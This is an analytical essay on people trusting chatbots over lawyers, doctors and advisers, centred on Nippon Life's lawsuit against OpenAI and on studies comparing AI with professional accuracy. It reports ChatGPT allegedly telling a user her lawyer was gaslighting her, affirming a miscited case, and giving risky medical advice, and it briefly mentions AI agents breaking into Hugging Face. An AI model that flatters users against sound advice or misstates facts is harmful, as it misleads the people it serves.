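Dela Torre worked for the logistics company Nippon Express USA, which had disability insurance from Nippon Life. The insurer began paying her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019. It stopped in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI, she sued in December 2022 and settled on January 2, 2024. In return for a payment, she gave up all claims connected with the policy. On January 24 the court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring the same claim again.

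A year later, on January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might have resulted from errors or missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on January 7 that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release and that she could not reopen the case.

Nippon Life alleges that she then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because his email invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. She fired her lawyers and continued without one, using ChatGPT for help.

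It is unclear how Nippon Life learned of this conversation. Bayles (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* that the allegation suggests some inside knowledge. Bayles also writes that Dela Torre complained in a court filing that the insurer was demanding her login credentials. Without a transcript, we can't tell whether ChatGPT also told her that her lawyer was right about the release.

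According to Nippon Life, her question and ChatGPT's answer were both about her lawyer's behaviour. A lawyer's email can be cold and still be right about the law. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* asserts that ChatGPT told her the lawyer's advice was wrong, but the complaint doesn't allege this about the reply to her question. ChatGPT may not have had to dispute the advice for her to reject it, because a client who believes her lawyer is manipulating her has little reason to accept anything he says about the law.

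### The motion and the later filings

On January 22, 2025, Dela Torre filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted the motion, which relied on Rule 60(b) of the federal court rules. That rule lets a judge set aside a final judgment for a few specific reasons. The lawyer's reply, as Nippon Life summarizes it, did not mention this exception. A client who then heard about it from a chatbot could easily conclude that the lawyer had misled her.

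However, the exception is narrow. Dela Torre's motion argued that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. It cited the part of the rule on fraud and misconduct, which covers the opposing party's conduct, not that of one's own lawyer. The motion also argued, as new evidence, that she had learned some of the terms only when she received the agreement after signing. Dela Torre could easily have checked that the rule exists, but she could not so easily have checked whether it applied to her case.

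The judge denied the motion on February 13, ruling that the settlement was valid and enforceable and that the plaintiff's second thoughts were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The day before, the plaintiff had sued two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup. On March 10 she added Nippon Life to that case, and the insurer says she brought back the claims she had given up in the settlement.

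Reports disagree about how many documents she filed. The table gives the numbers in the complaint, which run to March 4, 2026.

| Case | Filings that Nippon Life attributes to ChatGPT | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First suit, after the motion to reopen | 21 motions, 1 subpoena, 8 notices and statements | 30 |
| Second suit | Motions, memoranda, demands, petitions and requests | 44 |
| Second suit | Requests for judicial notice | 14 |

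The total is 87 documents, 30 from the first suit and 57 from the second. The 57 come from two lists, of 44 and 14, that share one document. The total excludes the motion to reopen and the complaints that opened and amended the second suit. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* gives only the 30 from the first suit. Without the requests for judicial notice, the total would be 74.

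A request for judicial notice asks a judge to accept a fact without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Dela Torre used one to list penalties from regulators in New York and Japan. Nippon Life says she misrepresented the New York order and confused the company with its Japanese parent. Dela Torre also demanded medical proof that the insurer's lawyer had been in an accident, after the court had given him more time. A lawyer would probably have advised her against both filings. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each of the 87 filings.

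One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal ruling about arbitration in a dispute over employee benefits. Nippon Life looked up the citation and found unrelated cases. When it asked ChatGPT, the chatbot said the ruling existed and summarised it, so a user who checked the citation that way could have been reassured. Bayles found a real case of that name, in which the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against Gateway on arbitration in 2011. The filing had the right name and outcome but the wrong court, year and subject.

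### What ChatGPT may have changed

If the allegations are true, Dela Torre relied too much on ChatGPT. It helped her with a motion that failed, and she had a better source in the lawyer who had told her the case was over. But she made several decisions, and ChatGPT may have influenced some much more than others.

On January 3, she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. Nippon Life says she began using ChatGPT for legal help around January 7, so if that is right, the chatbot did not give her the idea. It is more likely to have influenced her decision to fire her lawyers, which allegedly followed the conversation about gaslighting. ChatGPT also probably made it possible for her to file so many documents. Nippon Life argues that someone without legal training and with injured hands and elbows could not have written that many.

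Her decision to continue after February 13 is harder to explain by bad information, because by then a judge had confirmed what her lawyer had told her. She may still have trusted ChatGPT more than both of them, or wanted to keep fighting even though she expected to lose. According to Nippon Life, she later conceded in the second suit that the settlement was "final and enforceable".

Uploading a lawyer's email is also risky, even if the chatbot's answer is good, because the legal protection for what clients tell their lawyers may not cover what they tell a chatbot. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that this protection did not cover a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, because Claude was not his lawyer and its privacy policy allowed disclosure to others. Bayles contrasts this with rulings by magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado, who protected chatbot material that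 self-represented litigants had created while preparing their cases. Under these rulings, a client may have less protection before dismissing their lawyer than after, and Dela Torre allegedly uploaded the email before she fired hers.

### Nippon Life's claims against OpenAI

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. It is seeking $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and orders barring OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal help or practising law in Illinois. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that the suit does not name her as a defendant and blames only OpenAI.

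In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers, summarises OpenAI's arguments.

| Claim | What Nippon Life alleges | OpenAI's main objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement through ChatGPT and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it | ChatGPT can't intend anything, challenging a release doesn't break it, and Illinois bars such claims over conduct in an earlier lawsuit |
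| Abuse of process | Dela Torre used the courts to harass Nippon Life, and OpenAI helped her | The claim requires misuse of a measure such as an arrest or seizure, and filing too many motions is not enough |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court documents without a licence | ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, and only licensed lawyers can bring this claim |

Intent seems especially hard to prove. Nippon Life treats what Dela Torre typed as information that OpenAI had, and argues that the company designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, which gave it a reason to encourage her. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that the insurer also cites OpenAI's own description of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on a goal. But how agents behaved in a hacking incident is weak evidence of whether a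 chatbot intended to undo a settlement. A sycophantic chatbot would probably have praised the settlement just as readily if Dela Torre had said she was happy with it.

The first two claims are also in some tension. The interference claim requires Nippon Life to argue that ChatGPT led Dela Torre to break the settlement, but to show abuse of process, the company emphasises her own "sustained animosity" towards it. In July 2026 she filed a notice in the case complaining that Nippon Life portrays her as vengeful in one courtroom and as an "induced victim" in another. Both descriptions could be true, since an angry person may be easier to persuade, but the more of her conduct her anger explains, the weaker the argument that ChatGPT caused it.

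OpenAI's position has a weakness too. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", but also that it is "a helpful tool and research aid". Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to have it both ways. This is a little unfair, because a law book can be helpful without having skill or intentions, but ChatGPT, unlike a law book, can read a lawyer's email and tell the client what to think of it.

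OpenAI's usage policies now prohibit tailored legal advice, but sources disagree about when that change was made. Stanford Law School and National Law Review date it to October 2024, which would mean Dela Torre broke the rule from the start. The complaint dates it to October 29, 2025, more than nine months after her first alleged request for legal help and after most of the events in the case. Bayles also gives October 2025. RTÉ reports that, according to OpenAI, users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

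The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish wrote about it. That summer, the court put OpenAI's motion on hold while it considered whether to reassign the case as related to Dela Torre's lawsuits. If OpenAI wins because only lawyers can bring one claim and Illinois law bars another, the court will not have ruled on the quality of ChatGPT's advice.

### Whom the licensing rules protect

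Kalish argues that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help as ChatGPT would clearly have broken Illinois law. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend may not act as their lawyer. An Illinois statute from the 1800s bars any unlicensed person from practising law, and a 1917 law bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks the 1917 law is the more obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon Life sued under the older one, so whether ChatGPT is a "person" matters more than it would have under the 1917 law.

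Using software does not automatically protect a company from claims that it practised law without a licence. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a federal court in Missouri let customers pursue such a claim against LegalZoom for selling documents that its software prepared. However, LegalZoom employees reviewed those documents, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have read Dela Torre's motions before she filed them.

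*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) applies a Minnesota test under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. Pierga thinks ChatGPT would probably have been practising law without a licence if it were a person, because it assessed Dela Torre's situation and helped draft her filings. Arguably, a reasonable person would not rely on a chatbot after their own lawyer had told them the opposite in writing, but applying the test this way would give the least protection to the people who trust chatbots most.

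These rules exist mainly to protect clients from incompetent advisers. In this case, the client's opponent is using them, and the client objects. Dela Torre told the court in her second suit that the claim against OpenAI targets a tool designed to help people like her. Nippon Life has a real grievance, since bad legal advice can also be expensive for the other side. But an order that saves the insurer money could leave Dela Torre without help she values.

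In a Stanford Law School article, the lawyer Eran Kahana proposes that chatbots should be able to give general legal information but not to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation. Developers would have to build in refusals that users can't override. These refusals would probably have prevented the motion, but perhaps not the alleged reply about gaslighting, because Dela Torre had not asked a legal question. They could also have stopped ChatGPT from telling her that her lawyer was right.

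Such refusals would most hurt people who have no lawyer. Bayles notes that the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the US, reported in 2022 that it receives 1.9 million requests for help a year and that half are turned down. A chatbot may be the best source available to many of these people. But Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts told Bayles that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice." The two views conflict less if a chatbot can answer legal questions but gives different help to a user who has just uploaded their own lawyer's advice.

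### Two lawsuits over medical advice

Two lawsuits from 2026 make similar claims about medicine. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July after a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in his lungs, nearly killed him. He alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that it told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after another eight to ten episodes (Quartz, 2026). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that, by his account, the advice often came with spiritual guidance.

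Winters mainly alleges that ChatGPT kept him from seeking care, rather than that it persuaded him to reject a doctor's advice. Gentry's *A Pastor Asked ChatGPT For Medical Advice. It Didn’t End Well* quotes the lawsuit as saying that ChatGPT offered "specific regimens for prescription medications", which is the closest link to a doctor's decisions. If a doctor had prescribed those medicines differently, Winters was going against professional advice, perhaps without noticing.

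The alleged advice could have harmed the pastor in two ways. It may have delayed a diagnosis, and MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* reports that he also blames ChatGPT for telling him to remain largely immobile, which raises the risk of blood clots. To prove that the delay harmed him, his lawyers would need evidence that a doctor could have found or prevented the clot when he first asked about his symptoms. To prove harm from immobility, they would need to show how much he moved and that he would have moved more without the advice. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

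The other lawsuit more clearly involves a departure from treatment. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who died in 2026, are suing OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for gradually reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

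The chatbot's responsibility depends partly on what she would have done without it. If she would have kept taking the full dose, a schedule for stopping put her in danger. If she had already decided to stop at once, tapering might have been less dangerous, because stopping such medicines suddenly can cause severe seizures. Even then, ChatGPT may have made the decision feel safer than it was, and a doctor could have supervised the change or tried another medicine. The full conversation would help settle this, especially if it shows who first suggested stopping and whether ChatGPT told her to speak to her doctor.

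### Why mostly failures leave a record

One well-documented case is enough to show that a chatbot's advice can contribute to harm, and it can also show how. In Dela Torre's case, a question about her lawyer's motives allegedly led to the loss of the one adviser who could have corrected ChatGPT's legal arguments. Researchers can look for the same pattern elsewhere. But like the lawsuits over managers' decisions, these cases can't show how often this happens, because people who do well rarely go to court.

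If failures are much more likely to be published than successes, published cases can't show whether clients who reject their lawyer's advice after consulting a chatbot usually end up worse off. Suppose 10,000 clients reject the advice and 1,000 of them end up worse off. If one in 100 of these failures leads to a published case that mentions the chatbot, but only one in 5,000 of the other decisions does, there will be 10 published failures and about two published successes. Failures would then make up about 85% of the published cases but only 10% of the decisions. If 8,000 clients had ended up worse off instead, failures would make up more than 99% of the published cases.

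The chatbot's role is also easier to spot when its work is poor. Nippon Life's evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings includes phrasing typical of ChatGPT, small icons of the scales of justice and the false citation. A sound motion without these signs would look like a careful litigant's work, and if the judge granted it, few people would ask who drafted it. A client who rejects a settlement on a chatbot's advice and then gets a better one may also have to keep the terms secret.

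Lawyers and campaigners choose which failures become lawsuits. Winters has the support of Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and an institute at Temple University, according to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*. Such groups have good reason to pick cases with serious harm and detailed chat logs, so although the allegations may still be true, the cases are not typical of what happens when people ask ChatGPT about dizziness.

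Medical case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient in detail, have some advantages over lawsuits because the writers can use medical records and do not need to win damages. But the writer may be the doctor whose advice the patient rejected, and doctors have more reason to write about a patient who came back seriously ill than about one who refused surgery and recovered. A convincing report would include the chatbot's messages, the doctor's original advice and an independent opinion on whether following it would have prevented the harm.

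Many failures also go unrecorded. A patient may stop taking a medicine and never tell the doctor who treats the consequences. If a client drops a good claim on a chatbot's advice, there is no judgment to publish. Published cases therefore understate the number of failures, even though they overstate the share of decisions that fail.

To estimate that share, a clinic or law firm would have to follow everyone who declined its advice, ask whether they had consulted a chatbot, and have outside experts judge the decisions. It would also need to compare them with people who declined without using a chatbot, since patients refused treatment and clients fired lawyers before chatbots existed. People who left angry or found better help elsewhere would be the hardest to reach, and their outcomes could easily change the result.

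## When the chatbot is right and the expert is wrong

Some people who reject a professional's advice are right to do so. Professionals make mistakes, have little time for each client and may earn more from one recommendation than from another. The specialists in Sichuan had about nine minutes per patient, and doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics. Many people can't see a professional soon, or at all. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that attributes patients' growing use of chatbots mainly to poor access to care. Tax advice can cost hundreds of dollars, and Fortune reports that new clients may wait weeks because accountants are scarce.

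If nobody else is available, a chatbot only has to be better than guessing or searching the web. Someone who already has a professional's answer needs a stronger reason to follow the chatbot, and that depends on how often the chatbot is right when the two disagree. Most research instead measures how often each is right overall, which is simpler.

### Comparisons with doctors

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems with eight physicians on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Each system and physician questioned a simulated patient, then named a diagnosis and proposed tests and treatment. Other physicians rated the plans, and the table shows these ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

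| | Correct main diagnosis | Tests | Treatment | Treatment rated poor or very poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 | 26.3% |

The company behind Doctorina produced the research, and it benefits if AI looks better than doctors. But it has no reason to favor Claude or Kimi, and both performed nearly as well as its own product. A bigger concern is that the result may not apply to ordinary practice, because three of the eight physicians were still in training and nobody could examine a real patient.

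*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on 79 real cases from a Boston emergency room. Each suggested diagnoses, and two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing who had made them. At triage, when staff knew least about the patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. It led the better physician by nine patients. By hospital admission, the lead had shrunk to three patients (79.7% against 75.9%). The figures in the published version differ slightly, and Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives them as 67% for o1 and 55% for physicians. Since o1 dates from December 2024, current models would probably do better.

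However, o1 worked from hospital records, in which trained staff had already noted what seemed relevant. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could collect the facts itself. Google's AMIE, a system built to interview patients, chatted with 98 people before they saw a clinician about the same complaint. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and had it first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

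The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's conversation. The lack of a confirming test for 52 of the 98 final diagnoses also favoured them somewhat. Still, AMIE's results show that a system that asks the right questions can produce a good list of diagnoses from patients' own descriptions alone.

Doctors' advantage in choosing treatments is less certain. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better at weighing the options, which fits the AMIE result. But in Nkansah's cases, Claude Opus 5 scored 25 points higher than the physicians on treatment. A simulated patient doesn't have to pay for a drug or remember to take it, so those cases may have left out much of what makes a treatment plan practical.

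### Comparisons with lawyers

Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools, but they tested older products. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested newer ones by giving ChatGPT, three specialised tools and a group of lawyers the same set of about 200 research questions on US law. The lawyers could use anything except generative AI. Graders who didn't know the source of the answers scored them on accuracy, citations and clarity. The AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%.

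ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy alone. Losing a fifth of the points isn't obviously better than the old error rates, although the questions and scoring differed. More importantly, lawyers did worse than the AI products under the same rules.

Part of that gap may be due to style, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which probably lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer. Fewer of the lawyers' answers scored zero, and the lawyers did better than AI on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI has business ties to at least one of the companies it tested, and it let companies withdraw before publication. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that AI did better on 75% of questions, with an average lead of 31 points where it won, while lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they won. That would make the overall gap about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25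 × 9), but the reported scores differ by only 5 to 9.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) had 16 US law professors write and answer 40 questions of the kind students ask about contracts. The professors then compared anonymous answers in pairs. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. According to Lawfare, they flagged nearly 40% of one professor's answers as harmful. A client can therefore learn very little about their own lawyer from an average for experts.

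Chatbots vary widely in how accurately they answer legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a range of models on 305 multiple-choice questions, and accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did worse on procedural and administrative law (71% on average) than on labour law (81%), so a chatbot may explain a worker's rights correctly but get the procedure for enforcing them wrong.

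All these questions came with the relevant facts, so the tests didn't measure what happens when a client leaves out an important email. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), law professor Daniel Ho says "we know surprisingly little" about how legal AI performs. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers with limited funding test areas such as bankruptcy and child custody, where people are most likely to ask a consumer chatbot.

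### Tax and investment advice

Chatbots look weaker on tax. Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* cites a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time. In NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three chatbots did well on questions with a single correct answer, but they gave inconsistent answers when asked again and made assumptions about the taxpayer.

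WVU Today's *WVU expert details important considerations for taxpayers using AI for tax preparation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT told a tax researcher that eliminating taxes on tips was only a proposal, although a new federal law already let some workers deduct tips. An accountant should have known about the deduction, and a chatbot that searched the web might have found it. NerdWallet didn't ask accountants the same questions it asked chatbots, so its test can't show whether a chatbot or an accountant would be right when they disagree.

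For investments, the result depends on what the adviser charges. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes research in which AI recommendations produced 18% less wealth than a human adviser's before fees, mostly because the AI tools were too cautious. But if the adviser charged more than 1.03% a year, even the most cautious AI recommendation left the client with more money. Over 20 years, a fee of 1% a year takes about 18% of an investment (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), which can offset the gain from the adviser's better choices.

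Human advisers may also have conflicts of interest. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) finds that chatbots' advice broadly agrees with economists' theory of how people should save and invest over a lifetime, and suggests that chatbots could help people avoid the costs and biases of human advisers. But a chatbot can also have a conflict of interest if the company offering it wants to sell something. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive were less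 persuasive than the chatbot.

Even an unbiased chatbot depends on what the client tells it. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that questions written by people with more financial knowledge led to advice that produced more simulated wealth. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines how AI advisers use one answer they rely on heavily, how much risk the client wants to take. In a US panel, 41% of households answered this question differently two years later. When seven models advised 800 real household profiles, their recommended share of stocks varied widely when only that answer changed. Warning the models that such answers are unreliable made some models' recommendations more stable, but it also raised the recommended stock share for people unwilling to take any risk from 4% to 22%. A human adviser who has known a client for years has more information to go on than that one answer.

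### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a professional is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

chatbot right, professional wrong: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135

professional right, chatbot wrong: 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085

They therefore disagree in 22% of cases, and the chatbot is right in 0.135/0.22 = 61% of those. Someone who always follows the chatbot will be wrong in 39% of disagreements, even though the chatbot's overall error rate is only 10%. These percentages change a great deal with the accuracy of either adviser.

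| Chatbot's accuracy | Professional's accuracy | They disagree | Chatbot is right when they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 85% | 22% | 61% |
| 70% | 85% | 36% | 29% |
| 90% | 70% | 34% | 79% |

The second row shows what could happen if a non-expert's incomplete description lowers the chatbot's accuracy to 70%. The professional starts from the same description, but can ask questions and examine the patient or the documents. A fall of this size is plausible. In Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues' *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), 34 people asked four models about 212 health concerns in their own words, and physicians judged about 76% of the answers accurate. At 76%, the chatbot would be right in 36% of disagreements with an 85% accurate doctor. These were not yes-or-no questions and the models are more than a year old, so the 36% is only a rough guide. The participants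 in Bean's experiment did much worse at naming conditions, but the results from AMIE's patients show that a good interview can prevent much of the loss of accuracy.

#### A direct measurement

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to a US virtual clinic. An AI system made by K Health questioned patients, read their medical records and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to read the suggestions. Expert physicians later rated the AI's recommendations better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest.

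In 111 disagreements, the AI's and the physician's recommendations differed in quality and at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI's recommendation was better in 71 of these (64%) and the physician's in 40 (36%). The physicians' most common faults were skipping a needed test, treating without enough evidence and departing from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. The AI sometimes referred young, healthy people with COVID-19 to an emergency department unnecessarily.

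This is good evidence that an AI can be right in most serious disagreements with doctors, but it doesn't mean that ChatGPT would be. K Health's system was a set of specialised models rather than a chatbot. It also gave no advice when its confidence was low, as in 133 of the 639 otherwise suitable visits with complete records. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health funded the research and helped judge the cases.

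#### Shared errors

Professionals and chatbots may make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone and models learn partly from what professionals write. Suppose the chatbot is again 90% accurate and the professional 85%, but both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of 1.5%. Then only the professional is wrong in 7% of cases, and only the chatbot is wrong in 2%. They disagree in just 9% of cases, and the chatbot is right in 78% of those.

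Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the more accurate adviser when two advisers disagree, but they make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, two advisers who agree are wrong less than 2% of the time (0.015/0.78). In the example with shared errors, that rises to almost 9% (0.08/0.91).

Nkansah's cases suggest that such overlap is common. All five AI systems missed the main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of them every physician who saw the case missed it too. If the errors had been unrelated, one would expect every physician to miss the diagnosis in only two or three of the eight. These cases were invented, so some of their reference answers may have been debatable.

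#### Unequal stakes

Sometimes it is better to follow the advice that is less likely to be right. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with chest pain to go to hospital, while a chatbot's advice is to rest at home, and the chatbot's advice has a 61% chance of being right. Resting makes sense only if missing an emergency would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a needless trip (0.61/0.39). A missed heart attack is far worse than that, so the patient should go to hospital.

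The same reasoning can favour the chatbot even when it is probably wrong. If the doctor says to rest and a chatbot with a 29% chance of being right says to go to hospital, another examination is worthwhile if a missed emergency would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless trip (0.71/0.29). But always taking the more cautious advice would cause many needless trips if the chatbot recommended hospital to everyone, even though such a chatbot would almost never miss an emergency.

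#### Facts only the expert has examined

When one adviser has seen something the other hasn't, general accuracy can be nearly irrelevant. Some physicians in Zeltzer's study corrected the AI after seeing a burst blood vessel in the eye or a fungal infection in the mouth on video. Others heard patients contradict their earlier answers to the AI. A lawyer who has read an insurance policy may know about a payment limit that the client never mentioned. In such cases, the client should find out what the professional saw before comparing the two answers.

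Sometimes it is unclear what being right means. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* describes an experiment in which legally irrelevant facts swayed federal judges more than they swayed ChatGPT. The judges' response to those facts could be a flaw or a sign of wisdom. Either way, a client deciding whether to settle needs to know what a judge will do, and a lawyer who expects the judge to be sympathetic may predict that better than a chatbot that applies the rules more strictly.

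### Patients whom a chatbot helped

Lauren Bannon's doctors had dismissed some of her symptoms and given her a diagnosis that didn't fit. According to OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026), she entered months of symptoms and blood results into ChatGPT, which suggested Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. She then had an antibody test, and the high result led to scans and a biopsy that revealed thyroid cancer. She had surgery and radioactive iodine treatment, which she believes came in time to stop the cancer from spreading.

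OpenAI has an interest in telling this story, and her doctors' account might differ. ChatGPT also suggested Hashimoto's disease, not cancer, so the scans may have found the cancer partly by luck. But a blood test could show whether the suggestion was worth pursuing, so she didn't have to decide whether to trust ChatGPT over her doctors. The patient in China whose chatbot suggested shingles could likewise check with a second physician.

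Other success stories don't involve a mistaken professional. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with making them act in time, but no doctor seems to have told them to wait. Equally well-documented cases of a chatbot helping a client catch a lawyer's mistake are hard to find. They may not be rare, because a lawyer who corrects a mistake after a client's question has little reason to publicise it.

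### A useful second opinion or a loss of protection

A chatbot can be worth consulting for a second opinion even if it is too unreliable to follow. If its errors are independent of the professional's, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time will disagree with the professional in 90% of the cases where the professional is wrong. In the example with an 85% accurate professional, a client who asked for another look after every disagreement would do so in 22% of cases. With a 70% accurate chatbot, the client would ask in 36% of cases, which would still include 70% of the professional's errors.

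This argument is weaker when the chatbot and the professional make the same errors. If both are wrong in 8% of cases, the chatbot can reveal only 7 of the professional's 15 errors per 100 cases. The benefit also depends on how well the professional reviews the case after a disagreement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors can rely on models' wrong answers, so a disagreement may sometimes lead a professional to replace correct advice with a mistake.

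Advocates of using chatbots for second opinions need evidence from a trial with patients or clients who already have a professional's advice. Researchers would let half of them consult a chatbot, and independent experts would then judge every final decision. If chatbots work as a second opinion, the trial should find that they lead people to correct professionals' mistakes more often than to abandon good advice, after weighting each case by its consequences. Comparing the accuracy of chatbots and professionals can't show this, because it doesn't measure what people do with the answers.

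Others worry that people will lose the protection that comes with a professional. Taylor (2026), in *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, reports K. Dane Snowden's view that financial decisions should ultimately involve a human who is accountable for the advice. Snowden heads CFP Board, which certifies financial planners and so has an interest in people using them, but the concern is reasonable. A client can complain to a professional body or sue a negligent lawyer, while someone who followed a chatbot may have no comparable remedy, and nobody will check in a few weeks later.

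This argument is strongest when a chatbot replaces the professional, and much weaker when a client uses the chatbot to prepare better questions. It also needs evidence that accountability helps clients in practice. Researchers could compare how often people recover their losses after harmful advice from professionals and from chatbots, and test whether professionals' follow-up catches errors before they cause damage. If few harmed clients receive compensation, the right to complain protects them less than it appears to. People who could never afford a professional don't lose this protection by using a chatbot, because they never had it.

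## What reduces overreliance

If chatbots are often right, a remedy that only makes people trust them less will replace overreliance with underreliance. A good remedy would help people reject more wrong answers while still following the right ones. Researchers have tested several changes to chatbots in randomised experiments, but the case for changing professional practice, company rules or the law is based mostly on experience and argument.

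A remedy can improve people's results in an experiment without improving their judgment of the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. With the plainest advice, they correctly followed or overrode the AI 61.8% of the time. When the researchers broke the advice into parts and explained it, this rose to 66.9%. But participants had only become more willing to follow the AI, not better at telling good advice from bad. Across all versions, they overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and it had been right in about two-thirds of those, so they would have done better by always following it.

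### Asking for the missing facts

The earliest chance to reduce overreliance comes when the user asks a question. Hua and colleagues showed that a short instruction can make models ask questions before advising. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which presents a test for medical chatbots, gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. Dizziness with weakness on one side of the body would be an emergency, but a user who had skipped a meal and recovered quickly might need only self-care. A few targeted questions with a brief safety warning may therefore be better than a long answer covering every possibility.

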